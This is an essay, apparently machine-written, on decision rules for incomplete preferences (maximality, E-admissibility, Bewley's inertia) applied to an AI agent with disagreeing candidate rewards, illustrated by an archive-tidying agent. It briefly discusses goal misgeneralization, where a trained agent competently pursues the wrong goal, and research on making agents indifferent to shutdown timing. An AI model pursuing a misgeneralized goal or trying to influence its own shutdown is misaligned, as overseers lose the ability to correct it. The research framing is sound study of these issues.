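# Incomplete preferences, inertia and E-admissibility as conservative defaults when candidate rewards disagree

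## Candidate rewards that disagree, and options left unranked

In decision theory, preferences are incomplete when they leave some pairs of options neither ranked nor judged equally good. Standard expected utility theory rules this out with its completeness axiom, which requires that, of any two options, either one is better or the two are equally good. Economists, philosophers and statisticians have developed the theory without this axiom and proposed rules for choosing between unranked options. The statistician Peter Walley's maximality and the philosopher Isaac Levi's E-admissibility each give a set of permitted options. The economist Truman Bewley's inertia assumption keeps the chooser at a default, usually the status quo, unless another option is clearly better.

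An AI agent can need such a rule. Developers often train agents with a reward function, which assigns a number to what the agent does or brings about. After training, several reward functions may fit everything the agent learned equally well. These candidate rewards agree about the training situations but can disagree about a new one. The agent could pick one candidate, combine them into a single score, or decline to rank any two options on which the candidates disagree. Declining gives it incomplete preferences and doesn't settle what it should do.

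### Why more than one reward fits

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the problem as ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with the same behaviour, and notes that recent research has turned to learning the whole set of consistent rewards. If two rewards produce the same optimal behaviour, the data look the same whichever is correct, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that no estimator using only those data can tell them apart.

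The lecture note also shows how to build such rewards. For any function of the state, one can add to the reward at each step the function's expected discounted value at the next state, minus its value at the present one. These additions cancel over successive steps, so the best behaviour stays the same. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that, for a fixed environment and discount rate, this is essentially the only ambiguity that expert behaviour leaves. But the added term depends on the original environment's transition probabilities, so the additions may no longer cancel in an environment where actions lead to different states.

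Even unlimited demonstrations from one environment can leave the true reward ambiguous. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features and the same true reward but different layouts. Every reward that fits all optimal demonstrations in the first world also fits those in the second, but some rewards that fit the second do not fit the first. An agent taught only in the second world cannot rule out these rewards, which can lead it to act suboptimally in the first.

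Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study what this does to a trained agent. In their running example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" reward nearly the same behaviour. They call a maze non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the corner goal is also optimal for the cheese goal, and distinguishing otherwise. Training finds the best policy only to within some margin of error. If the share of distinguishing mazes in training is no larger than that margin, a policy that always heads for the corner can count as a success, even though it fails when the cheese is somewhere else.

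Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This works well in theory and fairly well in their experiments, but it assumes that developers can train in distinguishing situations and have a reliable reward signal there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that other assumptions may be necessary when every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one elsewhere. An agent that knows its training was ambiguous can at least keep considering all the candidate rewards.

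### The archive example

Suppose developers train an agent to tidy file archives. In every training archive, the clutter consists of exact duplicates, so clearing it reduces the number of files and leaves each document with one copy that is easy to find. Two candidate rewards, R1 ("fewer files") and R2 ("every file findable"), fit this training perfectly. The agent now meets a drive full of old drafts that people still search, and it has four options.

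| Option | What the agent does | Value under R1 | Value under R2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| D | Leave the drive alone | 0 | 0 |
| X | Delete the drafts | 10 | −6 |
| Y | Restore and index every version | −6 | 10 |
| Z | Index the drafts and remove exact duplicates | 1 | 1 |

Each number is an option's expected value under one candidate, calculated by multiplying the reward that the candidate assigns to each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. The −6 for X might come from a 60 per cent chance that someone needs a deleted draft, which has a reward of −10 under R2, and a 40 per cent chance that nobody does, which has a reward of 0. The agent uses the same probabilities in both columns and changes only the rewards.

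Option A is unanimously preferred to option B when every candidate gives A a higher expected value than B. Two options are incomparable when one candidate favours the first and another favours the second. Unanimity ranks only one of the six pairs in the table, Z over D. Most people would probably pick Z, but it is incomparable with both X and Y because the definition gives compromises no advantage.

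People who build decision aids already use this idea. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review "robust" methods that start from a class of possible models of a person's preferences, discard those that contradict what the person has said, and call one option necessarily preferred to another when every remaining model ranks it higher. In one example, the analyst knows only that someone prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0), where the numbers are scores on three criteria, and assumes that a score shared by both options makes no difference. The analyst can then infer that the person prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), but can't infer any preference between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2).

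Cailloux and Destercke distinguish such gaps, which come from missing information, from gaps that would remain in a fully specified preference. The archive could contain either kind, and the table would be the same in both cases. If the developers meant either R1 or R2, one question would settle which. If the people who use the drive care about both tidiness and searching, and have no settled way to trade one against the other, that question has no answer.

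### Unranked is different from tied

Two options can be incomparable without being equally good, so incomparability alone doesn't justify letting the agent toss a coin. Suppose a better deletion tool raises X from (10, −6) to (11, −5). The new X scores higher than the old one under both rewards, so if the old X and Y had been equally good, the new X would now beat Y. But the two are still incomparable, because X scores higher under R1, by 11 to −6, and Y scores higher under R2, by 10 to −5.

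Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* uses this test to distinguish indifference from what it calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two envelopes with three dollar bills in each will take whichever one gains a fourth. Someone with a preferential gap between careers as an accountant and a clown will probably stay torn if one salary rises by a dollar. Thornley defines preference by behaviour (an agent prefers what it would reliably choose), whereas the archive example starts from a set of rewards, but the same test applies to both.

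A gap of this sort also differs from a failure to notice small differences in utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person with a single utility function who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close enough. A large enough improvement to one option always lets that person tell them apart, but with two utility functions it may not make the options comparable. X's value under R1 could rise from 10 to 10,000 and X would still be incomparable with Y, so long as its value under R2 remained below 10.

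The difference also matters for training data, because human raters usually have to pick one of two answers and have no way to report that they cannot compare them. Benavoli and colleagues model a rational person with two utilities who, when forced to choose, blends them with a weight that varies between occasions. If such a person judges the archive options with a weight that averages one half and typically varies by about 0.05, they pick X over Y half the time, the improved X over Y about 73 times in 100, and the improved X over the original every time. A learner that assumes one utility plus noise would infer that X and Y are about equally good and that the rater is a little careless, and would miss the conflict between the two utilities.

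Benavoli and colleagues study the effect of forced choices in an "assistance game", in which a robot tries to serve a person whose utility it must learn, and can act, do nothing or defer. If the person is forced to choose, they look less than fully rational, and deferring is then never the best move for a robot that represents no uncertainty about their utility. If the person may answer "incomparable", and is in fact rational, neither acting at once nor doing nothing beats deferring. Their derivation assumes one way of resolving forced choices, but they point to other mechanisms with the same effect.

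### Disagreement in beliefs and disagreement in tastes

Walley, Levi and Bewley built their rules mainly for a chooser who knows what is worth having but is too unsure of the facts to settle on one probability for each event. This chooser has a credal set, which is a set of several probability distributions, and prefers one bet to another when the first has the higher expected utility under all of them. The archive agent instead has one view of the facts and two views of what is worth having. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the chooser's problem "indecisiveness in beliefs" and the agent's "indecisiveness in tastes".

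Much of the theory for uncertain probabilities also applies to uncertain rewards, because an expected value is a sum of probabilities times utilities, and either factor can be uncertain. Both cases produce a table with a row for each option and a column for each probability distribution or reward function. A rule that uses only the table works the same way in both. Benavoli and colleagues translate two of the rules. Keeping every option that no other option beats across a list of utilities corresponds to maximality, and keeping every option that is best for at least one utility corresponds to E-admissibility.

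In the theory of tastes, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that one may doubt whether a person can always say which of two things they prefer. They mentioned a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" but left it undeveloped. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without assuming that preferences are complete. *Unanimity of two selves in decision making* (2024) quotes Aumann calling completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He found it hard to accept even as an ideal of rationality.

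Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects whatever rankings exist, but such a function also ranks the pairs that were left unranked. In the archive, R1 + R2 would qualify. It gives D, X, Y and Z the scores 0, 4, 4 and 2, which correctly puts Z above D. But it also ranks X and Y as equal and puts both above Z, and one cannot tell from the four scores which of these rankings had unanimous support.

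Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, keep the whole set. They consider lotteries, meaning probability distributions over prizes, and drop completeness while keeping two other standard axioms. Independence says that mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, preserves their ranking; continuity says that rankings survive the passage to a limit. Their theorem, for prize spaces that satisfy a technical condition (compactness), is that a preference obeys these axioms exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

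p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. Unanimity across a set of utilities is therefore what expected utility theory turns into without completeness. Nobody has to bolt it on as an extra voting rule.

The theorem and the archive's definition of unanimous preference treat ties differently. The theorem uses "at least as high", so an option worth (1, 0) is strictly better than D because it gains under one candidate and loses under none. The archive's definition requires a strictly higher value in every column, which (1, 0) does not have. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, characterises the preferences for which a compact set of utilities can preserve strict preferences as well as indifferences.

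Real agents will often be unsure about both the facts and the reward. *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty* (Riella, 2015) covers preferences with several beliefs and several tastes at once. In the archive example, each column would stand for a reward paired with an estimate of how often people search the drafts. Extra columns can only remove unanimous preferences.

### What happens when the units change

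Multiplying every R2 value by 100 changes X to (10, −600), Y to (−6, 1,000) and Z to (1, 100). The order within the R2 column stays the same, so Z is still unanimously preferred to D and the other five pairs are still incomparable. Adding a constant to a column also leaves these comparisons unchanged.

The general uniqueness result in the 2002 draft *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* is that two sets of utilities yield the same unanimous ranking exactly when they generate the same closed cone once all constants are included. A cone contains every sum of its members with non-negative weights. Changing a candidate's unit or zero point therefore doesn't affect the ranking. Neither does adding a candidate that is a sum of the others with non-negative weights, so adding R1 + R2 as a third column would leave every comparison unchanged.

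This is a useful property for learned rewards, because optimal behaviour does not reveal their units. An agent that maximises a reward does the same things when every reward doubles. Averages of several rewards do depend on the units, so an arbitrary choice of units can decide what the agent does. With equal weights, the averages in the original table are 2 for X, 2 for Y, 1 for Z and 0 for D. If R2 is multiplied by 100, Y leads with 497, X falls to −295, and the agent restores everything. If R1 is multiplied by 100 instead, the agent deletes everything, including the drafts.

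A worst-case rule looks safer, but its choice depends on each reward's zero point and units. In the original table it chooses well, picking Z, whose lower score of 1 is better than D's 0 and the −6 of X and Y. Adding 20 to every R1 value doesn't change what R1 recommends, but Y becomes (14, 10), and the rule now picks Y because its lower score is 10. Fixing the zero at D prevents this, but the units still matter. Z beats a new option worth (3, 0.5) on worst case, by 1 to 0.5, but if R2 is multiplied by 10, the new option wins by 3 to 1.

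This difficulty does not arise with a credal set, because one utility function supplies the scale for every column. When the disagreement is over tastes instead of beliefs, the unanimous ranking applies unchanged, but rules that use averages or worst cases need someone to say how much R1 is worth a unit of R2.

When scale is ignored, an option worth (1,000, −0.01) is incomparable with D, just as X is. If the developers could vouch for a common scale, refusing to use it would mean giving up a very large gain to avoid a trivial loss.

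### Incomplete objectives for AI

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* made an early case for building incompleteness into AI systems. The argument starts from population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies a handful of very plausible principles. The proofs construct a cycle in which each population must be at least as good as the one before, yet the last must be worse than the first. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have totally ordered objectives, and proposes a comparison that can return "better", "worse", "equal" or "incommensurate". This breaks the cycle only if at least two of its comparisons become uncertain, because a single uncertain comparison could be inferred from the others by transitivity.

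Eckersley also points out that a weighted sum of total and average wellbeing needs an exchange rate between their units. A rate that seems sensible for today's population may leave the average with no influence once technology allows a much larger population. More elaborate blends have versions of the same problem. An alternative in the same paper assigns probabilities to which of two outcomes is better, which gives an undecided agent more information to act on. If preferences are simply incomplete, without these probabilities, Eckersley lists six possible responses and calls none of them ideal: the agent could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie.

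Others have proposed leaving options unranked for different reasons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a single-number reward cannot express the gaps that arise when people hold several values with no common measure, and suggest vector-valued rewards or interval-valued utilities. Thornley wants agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and being shut down later, so that they will not give up anything to influence the timing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained deep reinforcement-learning agents towards this in simple grid worlds. Thornley's gaps are deliberate and meant to last, whereas the archive agent's gap comes from what its training left open and would close if the developers could say which reward they meant.

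## Maximality and E-admissibility: which options each rule permits

An agent that leaves X, Y and Z unranked still has to decide what to do about the drive. Maximality and E-admissibility each rule out some options and permit the rest. In the archive case, maximality permits Z, the compromise, but E-admissibility rules it out.

Levi introduced E-admissibility in 1974 and developed it in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and *Hard Choices* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, one of his motives was the view that it can be rational to make no determinate probability judgement. Walley's maximality comes from his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

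### The two definitions

Take a credal set P and a finite menu A, and write E_p[a] for the expected utility of option a under the probability distribution p. De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives the rules in a form equivalent to this:

- E-admissibility permits a if there is some p in P such that, for every other option b in A, E_p[a] ≥ E_p[b].
- Maximality permits a if, for every other option b in A, there is some p in P such that E_p[a] ≥ E_p[b].

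The two rules differ only in the order of their quantifiers, as the blog post *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* points out. E-admissibility requires a single distribution under which the option is at least as good as every rival, while maximality allows a different distribution for each rival. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, picture the credal set as a committee of experts. An option is E-admissible if at least one expert thinks it is the best on the menu. It is maximal if, for every rival, at least one expert likes it no less than that rival, even if those experts disagree with one another.

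Maximality therefore removes an option only when some rival has a higher expected utility under every distribution. Walley's version also removes an option if a rival yields at least as much utility in every state and more in at least one, but this makes no difference to the examples below. Neither rule removes every option from a finite menu, since under each distribution some option has the highest expected utility.

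For the archive agent, candidate rewards take the place of the distributions. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, already allows for this by representing a person's values as a set of permissible utility functions. He calls an option V-admissible if it passes the E-admissibility test under this set, and V-maximal if it passes the maximality test. When the facts are uncertain too, he pairs every permissible distribution with every permissible utility function.

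Z over D is the only ranking shared by all the candidate rewards, so maximality removes D and permits X, Y and Z. E-admissibility permits the top-ranked option in each column, which is X under R1 and Y under R2.

Levi also considers mixtures, because his credal sets are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. With weight w on R1 and 1 − w on R2, X scores 10w − 6(1 − w) = 16w − 6, and Y scores 10 − 16w. Both score 2 at w = 1/2, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 2. Z scores 1 at every weight, so Z is not the best option under any mixture.

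The mixtures would have mattered if the compromise Z were slightly better. If it were worth (3, 3), neither candidate would rank it top, but an equal mixture would, by 3 to 2. Anyone who uses E-admissibility therefore has to decide whether mixtures count. If the developers meant exactly one of the candidates, a mixture represents uncertainty about which, with w as the probability that R1 is right, and it is hard to see why the agent should ignore it. If the candidates are two values that people hold at once, w sets a rate of exchange between them. Maximality doesn't require this decision, because adding mixtures doesn't change which preferences are unanimous.

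Averaging rewards usually makes the result depend on their units, but not when every weight is considered. Multiplying R2 by 100 changes which weight produces which ranking, but the set of rankings stays the same. Units matter again if the weights are restricted. With w between 0.4 and 0.6, E-admissibility permits both X and Y in the original units, but only Y after R2 is multiplied by 100.

### Where the rules agree

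Every E-admissible option is maximal. If a is E-admissible, some candidate r scores it at least as high as every other option on the menu. No option b can then be unanimously preferred to a, because b would have to score higher than a under every candidate, including r. Z shows that the converse fails.

The two rules always agree when the menu has only two options. Each option then has one rival, so a candidate reward that supports it against that rival supports it against the whole menu. Both rules permit Z when its only rival is X or Y. They disagree about Z only when X and Y are both on the menu.

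The two rules also agree on convex menus, which contain every lottery over their members (for example, "toss a coin, then do X on heads and Y on tails"). Walley proved this for credal sets that are convex and closed, meaning that they include their own boundary. To see why, suppose that a is not E-admissible, and a chooser plays a game against an opponent. The chooser picks a lottery over the menu, the opponent picks weights on the candidates, and the chooser wins the lottery's value minus a's value under those weights. Since a is not optimal under any weights, a chooser who sees the weights first can always win a positive amount. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, seeing them first gives no advantage in a game of this kind, so some single lottery wins a positive amount against all weights. That lottery has a higher value than a under every candidate, so maximality also removes a.

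The lottery that beats Z is a fair coin toss between X and Y, worth (2, 2). Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the chooser can always build such a lottery from E-admissible options alone.

### Six bets on a coin

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares several rules on one problem. Someone must choose among six bets on a coin, knowing only that the chance of heads lies between 28 and 70 per cent.

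| Option | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain at 28% heads | Expected gain at 70% heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

Expected gain is linear in the chance of heads, so a bet with a higher expected gain than another at both ends of the range has a higher one throughout. Option 5 beats option 4 at both ends, and so does option 1 against option 6, though only narrowly at the upper end. Maximality therefore removes options 4 and 6 and permits {1, 2, 3, 5}.

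E-admissibility permits options 1, 2 and 3. Option 2 has the highest expected gain when the chance of heads is below 40 per cent, option 3 when it is between 40 per cent and two-thirds, and option 1 when it is above two-thirds. Option 5 comes close at 40 per cent, where options 2 and 3 both have an expected gain of 2.4, but it never has the highest. Worst-case choice nevertheless selects only option 5, because its lowest expected gain is the highest of the six.

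Troffaes also includes interval dominance, a cruder filter that removes an option only if its highest expected gain is below another option's lowest. It removes option 4, whose highest expected gain of 2.30 is below option 5's lowest of 2.35. It keeps option 6, whose highest is 2.78, so the permitted set is {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. Interval dominance never removes an option that maximality keeps.

Interval dominance suits probabilities better than rewards, because it compares the values of two options in different columns. In the archive it removes D, whose highest value of 0 is below Z's lowest value of 1. Adding 20 to every R2 value doesn't change R2's ranking of the options, but it raises D's highest value to 20. Interval dominance then permits D, although Z still scores higher than D under both candidates.

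### The case for E-admissibility

Troffaes objects to option 5 because a lottery beats it. Taking option 2 with probability 20 per cent and option 3 with probability 80 per cent gives an expected gain of 2.4 on either heads or tails, against 2.35 for option 5. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option in this way. Under some distribution, that option's expected value is at least as high as any other option's, and a lottery's expected value is a weighted average of the expected values of its options, so it can't be higher.

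I find the argument weaker than it looks.

 

If the agent can run the lottery, the lottery is on the menu, and maximality removes the losing option too. If it cannot, no available option beats the losing one. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that lotteries are available. Levi disagrees, noting that if every menu contained all lotteries, nobody would ever face a choice between just two options.

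Levi's own case therefore rests on the principle that an agent in doubt about which distribution to use should treat every distribution it has not ruled out as usable, and should choose an option that is best under at least one of them. He argues that one should never judge an option admissible when no permissible evaluation makes it optimal, just as one should never judge a proposition true after ruling it out as a possibility.

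He also uses two versions of a bet to argue that maximality discards information. In the first, gamble G1 pays $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, G2 does the reverse, and R pays nothing. In the second, the gambles win $45 or lose $55. The chance that the hypothesis is true could be anything from 0 to 1. In both versions any two of the three options are incomparable, so maximality permits all three. But someone who thinks the hypothesis is as likely as not expects to gain $5 from either gamble in the first version and to lose $5 in the second. E-admissibility permits R only in the second version, where R is the best option for some probabilities of the hypothesis.

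The same change is possible in the archive. If X is worth (6, −10) and Y is worth (−10, 6), each does more harm than good on an equal weighting. Every pairwise comparison stays the same, so maximality gives the same answer as before. But Z is now top for any w between 5/16 and 11/16, so E-admissibility with mixtures permits it. The information maximality misses doesn't depend on a common scale for the two rewards. The coin toss between X and Y beats Z under both candidates in the original table but not after the change, whatever units each reward is measured in.

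Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane generalise the point in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. They study agents who permit exactly the options that are best for some pair of a probability and a utility in a fixed set, and show that such choices distinguish any two different sets of probabilities. Pairwise comparisons cannot always do so, even with lotteries on the menu. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three states and three bets. One bet pays 0.2 in every state, another pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, and the third, g, pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states respectively. Their set of probabilities excludes part of its boundary, and g is among the best bets only on that part. So g is not E-admissible, yet no lottery over the other two bets beats it under every probability in the set. Adding one endpoint of the missing part makes g E-admissible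 without changing which options maximality permits. A finite list of candidate rewards with all its mixtures is a closed set, so the two rules cannot differ in this way there.

### The case for maximality

Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, wants a theory of choice to allow compromises that are never best but always nearly best. Suppose three options are worth (100, 97), (97, 100) and (98, 98) under two candidate rewards. No weighting of the candidates ranks the third option first, since one of the others always scores at least 98.5, so E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality permits it, and it is never more than 2 points short of the best under either candidate, whereas each of the others can fall 3 short. Bradley suggests we might at least want to keep the freedom to choose such an option, and points out that an agent could want this just because it dislikes not knowing which evaluation is right,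 even if it isn't averse to ordinary risk.

Maximality also gives a clearer reason for each exclusion. Whenever it removes an option, another option on the same menu ranks higher under every candidate reward, as Z does over D. E-admissibility removes Z even though no single option beats it under every candidate. X, for example, is better than Z under R1 but much worse under R2. If someone asked why the agent may delete the drafts but may not index them, the explanation would have to rely on weighted averages.

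The two rules also differ when menus are combined. If maximality permits an option in each of several menus, it also permits that option in the combined menu, a property choice theorists call gamma. E-admissibility lacks this property, since it permits Z alongside X and alongside Y, but not alongside both. Levi accepts this result. In his view, picking Z over X commits the agent only to the claim that Z is best under some permissible evaluation, and once Y is added, Z may not be best under any of them. He considers it neither a virtue nor a vice that maximality stays closer to an ordinary ranking.

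The choice between maximality and E-admissibility depends on what the agent can do with lotteries and how much a near miss matters. If the agent can randomise freely, the rules permit the same options, so the choice makes no difference. If it can't, maximality seems the better filter for cases like the archive, because Z's only fault is that it loses to an act the agent cannot perform.

### What each rule assumes

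De Bock identifies the assumptions that separate the rules. He takes rejecting an option to mean that the agent is convinced something else on the menu is better by some positive margin, even if the agent cannot say which option or how large the margin is. From this and a few principles about combining gambles, he derives the conditions for what he calls an Archimedean choice function. Both rules satisfy all of these conditions, including the condition that adding the same gamble to every option on the menu does not change which ones are rejected.

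Each rule then follows from its own additional axiom. Roughly, a choice function is *mixing* if adding mixtures of a menu's options to that menu never causes a previously permitted option to be rejected. It is *binary* if it permits an option from a menu exactly when it permits that option in a pairwise choice against each of the others. De Bock proves that a choice function is both Archimedean and mixing exactly when it applies E-admissibility to some set of probabilities, and both Archimedean and binary exactly when it applies maximality to some such set.

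Each rule violates one axiom, and Z is the counterexample in both cases. Maximality is not mixing, because it permits Z from {X, Y, Z} but rejects it once the coin toss between X and Y is added to the menu. E-admissibility permits Z in both pairs but rejects it from the three, so the rule is not binary. De Bock shows that an Archimedean choice function with both properties maximises expected utility under a single probability. The two rules therefore permit the same options on all finite menus only when the set of probabilities has only one member.

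### Computing the permitted set

With a short list of candidate rewards, maximality needs only arithmetic. For n options there are n² − n ordered pairs, and for each pair one checks whether the first option scores higher in every column. The archive has 12 pairs. When a credal set is given by constraints instead of a list, as in Troffaes's setting, each check is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

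Checking n options for E-admissibility takes n linear programs, one for each option. Each program searches for weights under which its option does at least as well as every rival. For Z, it needs a w with 16w − 6 ≤ 1 and 10 − 16w ≤ 1. The first condition requires w to be at most 7/16 and the second requires it to be at least 9/16, so no weight satisfies both and Z is not E-admissible.

Interval dominance needs only 2n calculations, and Troffaes suggests running it first to reduce the number of options. In *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (2019), this extra step helped only two of the four algorithms tested for maximality, and helped them most when it could remove many options.

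All this assumes that someone has already specified the set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) starts instead from a list of options that a person has definitely rejected from particular menus. It keeps every probability distribution consistent with those rejections and applies E-admissibility to the result. If someone rejects v1 from {v1, v5, v6}, then v5 or v6 must be better, but the agent does not learn which. The algorithm tries every combination of these possibilities across the rejections and solves a linear problem for each.

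Such rejections can leave a set of probabilities that is not convex, and this can change which options are permitted. In the worked example there are three possible states, and the person's rejections imply that the first is more likely than the third, that the second and third each have a probability above 0.1, and that either the third is below 0.3 or the second is below 0.2. The agent then chooses among two gambles and a "do nothing" option that pays zero in every state. E-admissibility rejects "do nothing" because it is best only if the second state has a probability of at least 0.25 and the third at least one-third, which the rejections rule out. Making the set convex would add (0.36, 0.295, 0.345), the average of (0.31, 0.40, 0.29) and (0.41, 0.19, 0.40). "Do nothing" is best under that average, so E-admissibility would then permit it.

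### Degrees of admissibility

Jansen and colleagues propose a criterion between maximality and E-admissibility. An option passes if, for each rival, it does at least as well as that rival under some distribution, and no two of these distributions are more than ε apart. At ε = 0, the same distribution must work for every rival, so the criterion is E-admissibility. When ε is large enough to allow any pair of distributions, the criterion is maximality. In the committee example, ε limits how far apart the experts who defend an option may be.

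Their example has two states, with the probability of the first between 0.3 and 0.8. One act yields 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another does the reverse. Two compromises yield (0.4, 0.4) and (0.6, 11/35). Both compromises have a lowest expected value of 0.4, so worst-case choice ranks them equally, and neither is E-admissible. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the two states' probabilities, the uneven compromise passes at ε = 0.2 and the even one only at 0.6. Jansen and colleagues suggest this could be a reason to prefer the uneven one.

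They also measure how firmly an option is E-admissible. Its maximal extent is the greatest distance between two distributions under which it ranks top. The set of these distributions can be long and thin and still have a large maximal extent, so they add a uniform extent, based on the largest cube-like shape that fits inside the set. In the example, the act that pays in the first state has a maximal extent of 0.3 and a uniform extent of 0.15, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for its mirror image.

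When these measures are applied to rewards instead of probabilities, the rewards need a common scale, because their units affect how close an option comes to being E-admissible. In the archive, Z has support against X when w is at most 7/16 and against Y when w is at least 9/16. The gap is 1/8 in w, or ε = 0.25 when the differences in both weights are added. Multiplying R2 by 100 lowers the required ε to about 0.01, even though changing a reward's units affects neither how it ranks the options nor whether Z is E-admissible.

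### Choosing inside the permitted set

Both rules can leave several options, but the agent will take only one. De Bock distinguishes two readings of the remaining set: either every option in it counts as chosen and any of them will do, or the agent has rejected everything outside it and lacks the information to choose within it. Decadt and colleagues explicitly adopt the second reading. They call their method conservative because it rejects as few options as possible, which is different from acting cautiously.

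E-admissibility and maximality return sets of options, so reaching a decision requires a further step. The same issue arises in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), which studies the value of gathering more data. The analysis can give a single figure only after one adds a convention for selecting from the set.

Levi's lexicographic theory applies E-admissibility first and uses other considerations, such as what he calls security, only to choose among the options that remain. If security means the highest minimum expected value, then in Troffaes's coin problem it selects option 3 from {1, 2, 3}, with a minimum of 2.28. Worst-case choice over the whole menu would select option 5, but E-admissibility has already removed it.

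The order makes a large difference in the archive case. E-admissibility leaves only X and Y, which tie under the security criterion because both have a lowest value of −6. Doubling R2 would break the tie in favour of Y, but rescaling a reward is a poor reason to restore every version of every draft. If maximality is applied first, the same criterion selects Z. Troffaes proves that a worst-case choice is always maximal, so applying maximality first never changes what the worst-case rule would select, and the result still depends on units and zero points.

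An agent could also pick at random among the permitted options. The post on self-recommending theories tests whether an agent that does this would choose its own rule over another. The agent thinks that one of two states has a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, and it will face a menu of three options with whole-number payoffs, with every such menu equally likely. Under every probability in its range, both E-admissibility and maximality with random picking have a lower expected utility than maximising with the single probability 0.35, so by its own standards the agent should drop its rule and use the midpoint. The result depends on the random picking and on the assumed spread of menus, and an agent with several rewards has no obvious midpoint until someone fixes the rewards' units. Despite these limits, the result shows a real drawback of picking at random from the permitted set.

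### Whether "nothing is preferred to it" is enough

Bradley uses the name "maximality is sufficient for permission" for the claim that an option is permissible whenever nothing is strictly preferred to it. This sounds almost like a definition of permission. The philosopher Martin Peterson has defended a version of the claim about betterness, arguing that value should guide choice. If a ranking captures everything about the options' value and no option ranks above a given one, it is hard to see what could count against choosing it.

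Levi rejects the claim that every maximal option is permissible because he requires an option to be best under some permissible evaluation. Bradley rejects it because a series of choices, each permitted when the agent makes it, can end in something worse than the agent could have had. E-admissibility does not remove this problem. Bradley keeps most of the usual links between preference and permission. An option strictly better than all others is obligatory, an option at least as good as all others is permissible, and an option to which something else is preferred is impermissible. His principles don't determine whether an option is permissible if it is merely maximal, meaning that nothing is preferred to it but it is not at least as good as all others.

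Where there is no guidance, Bradley uses a distinction that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in 1977 between choosing for a reason and picking when reasons don't settle the matter. Buridan's ass, standing between two identical bales of hay, should just pick one, because neither pick would be a mistake. Bradley argues that picking between incomparable options is different, because some ways of doing it are more rational than others. He proposes picking in a way that fits the commitments implicit in earlier choices. He builds on the work of Ruth Chang, who holds that when the given reasons don't decide between the options, a person can create a new reason by an act of will.

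If being maximal is enough to make an option permissible, the archive agent may delete the drafts now. Otherwise, deletion is merely not yet excluded, and the agent needs a further reason to choose X over Y or Z. Both rules exclude leaving the drive alone (D) while it waits for such a reason, because Z is better than D under both candidate rewards.

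## Bewley's inertia: leaving the default only for a unanimous improvement

Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) assumes that a person has a status quo and accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Maximality and E-admissibility, by contrast, treat every option on the menu alike, whatever the agent is already doing. Bewley's title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot.

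### Incompleteness and inertia are separate assumptions

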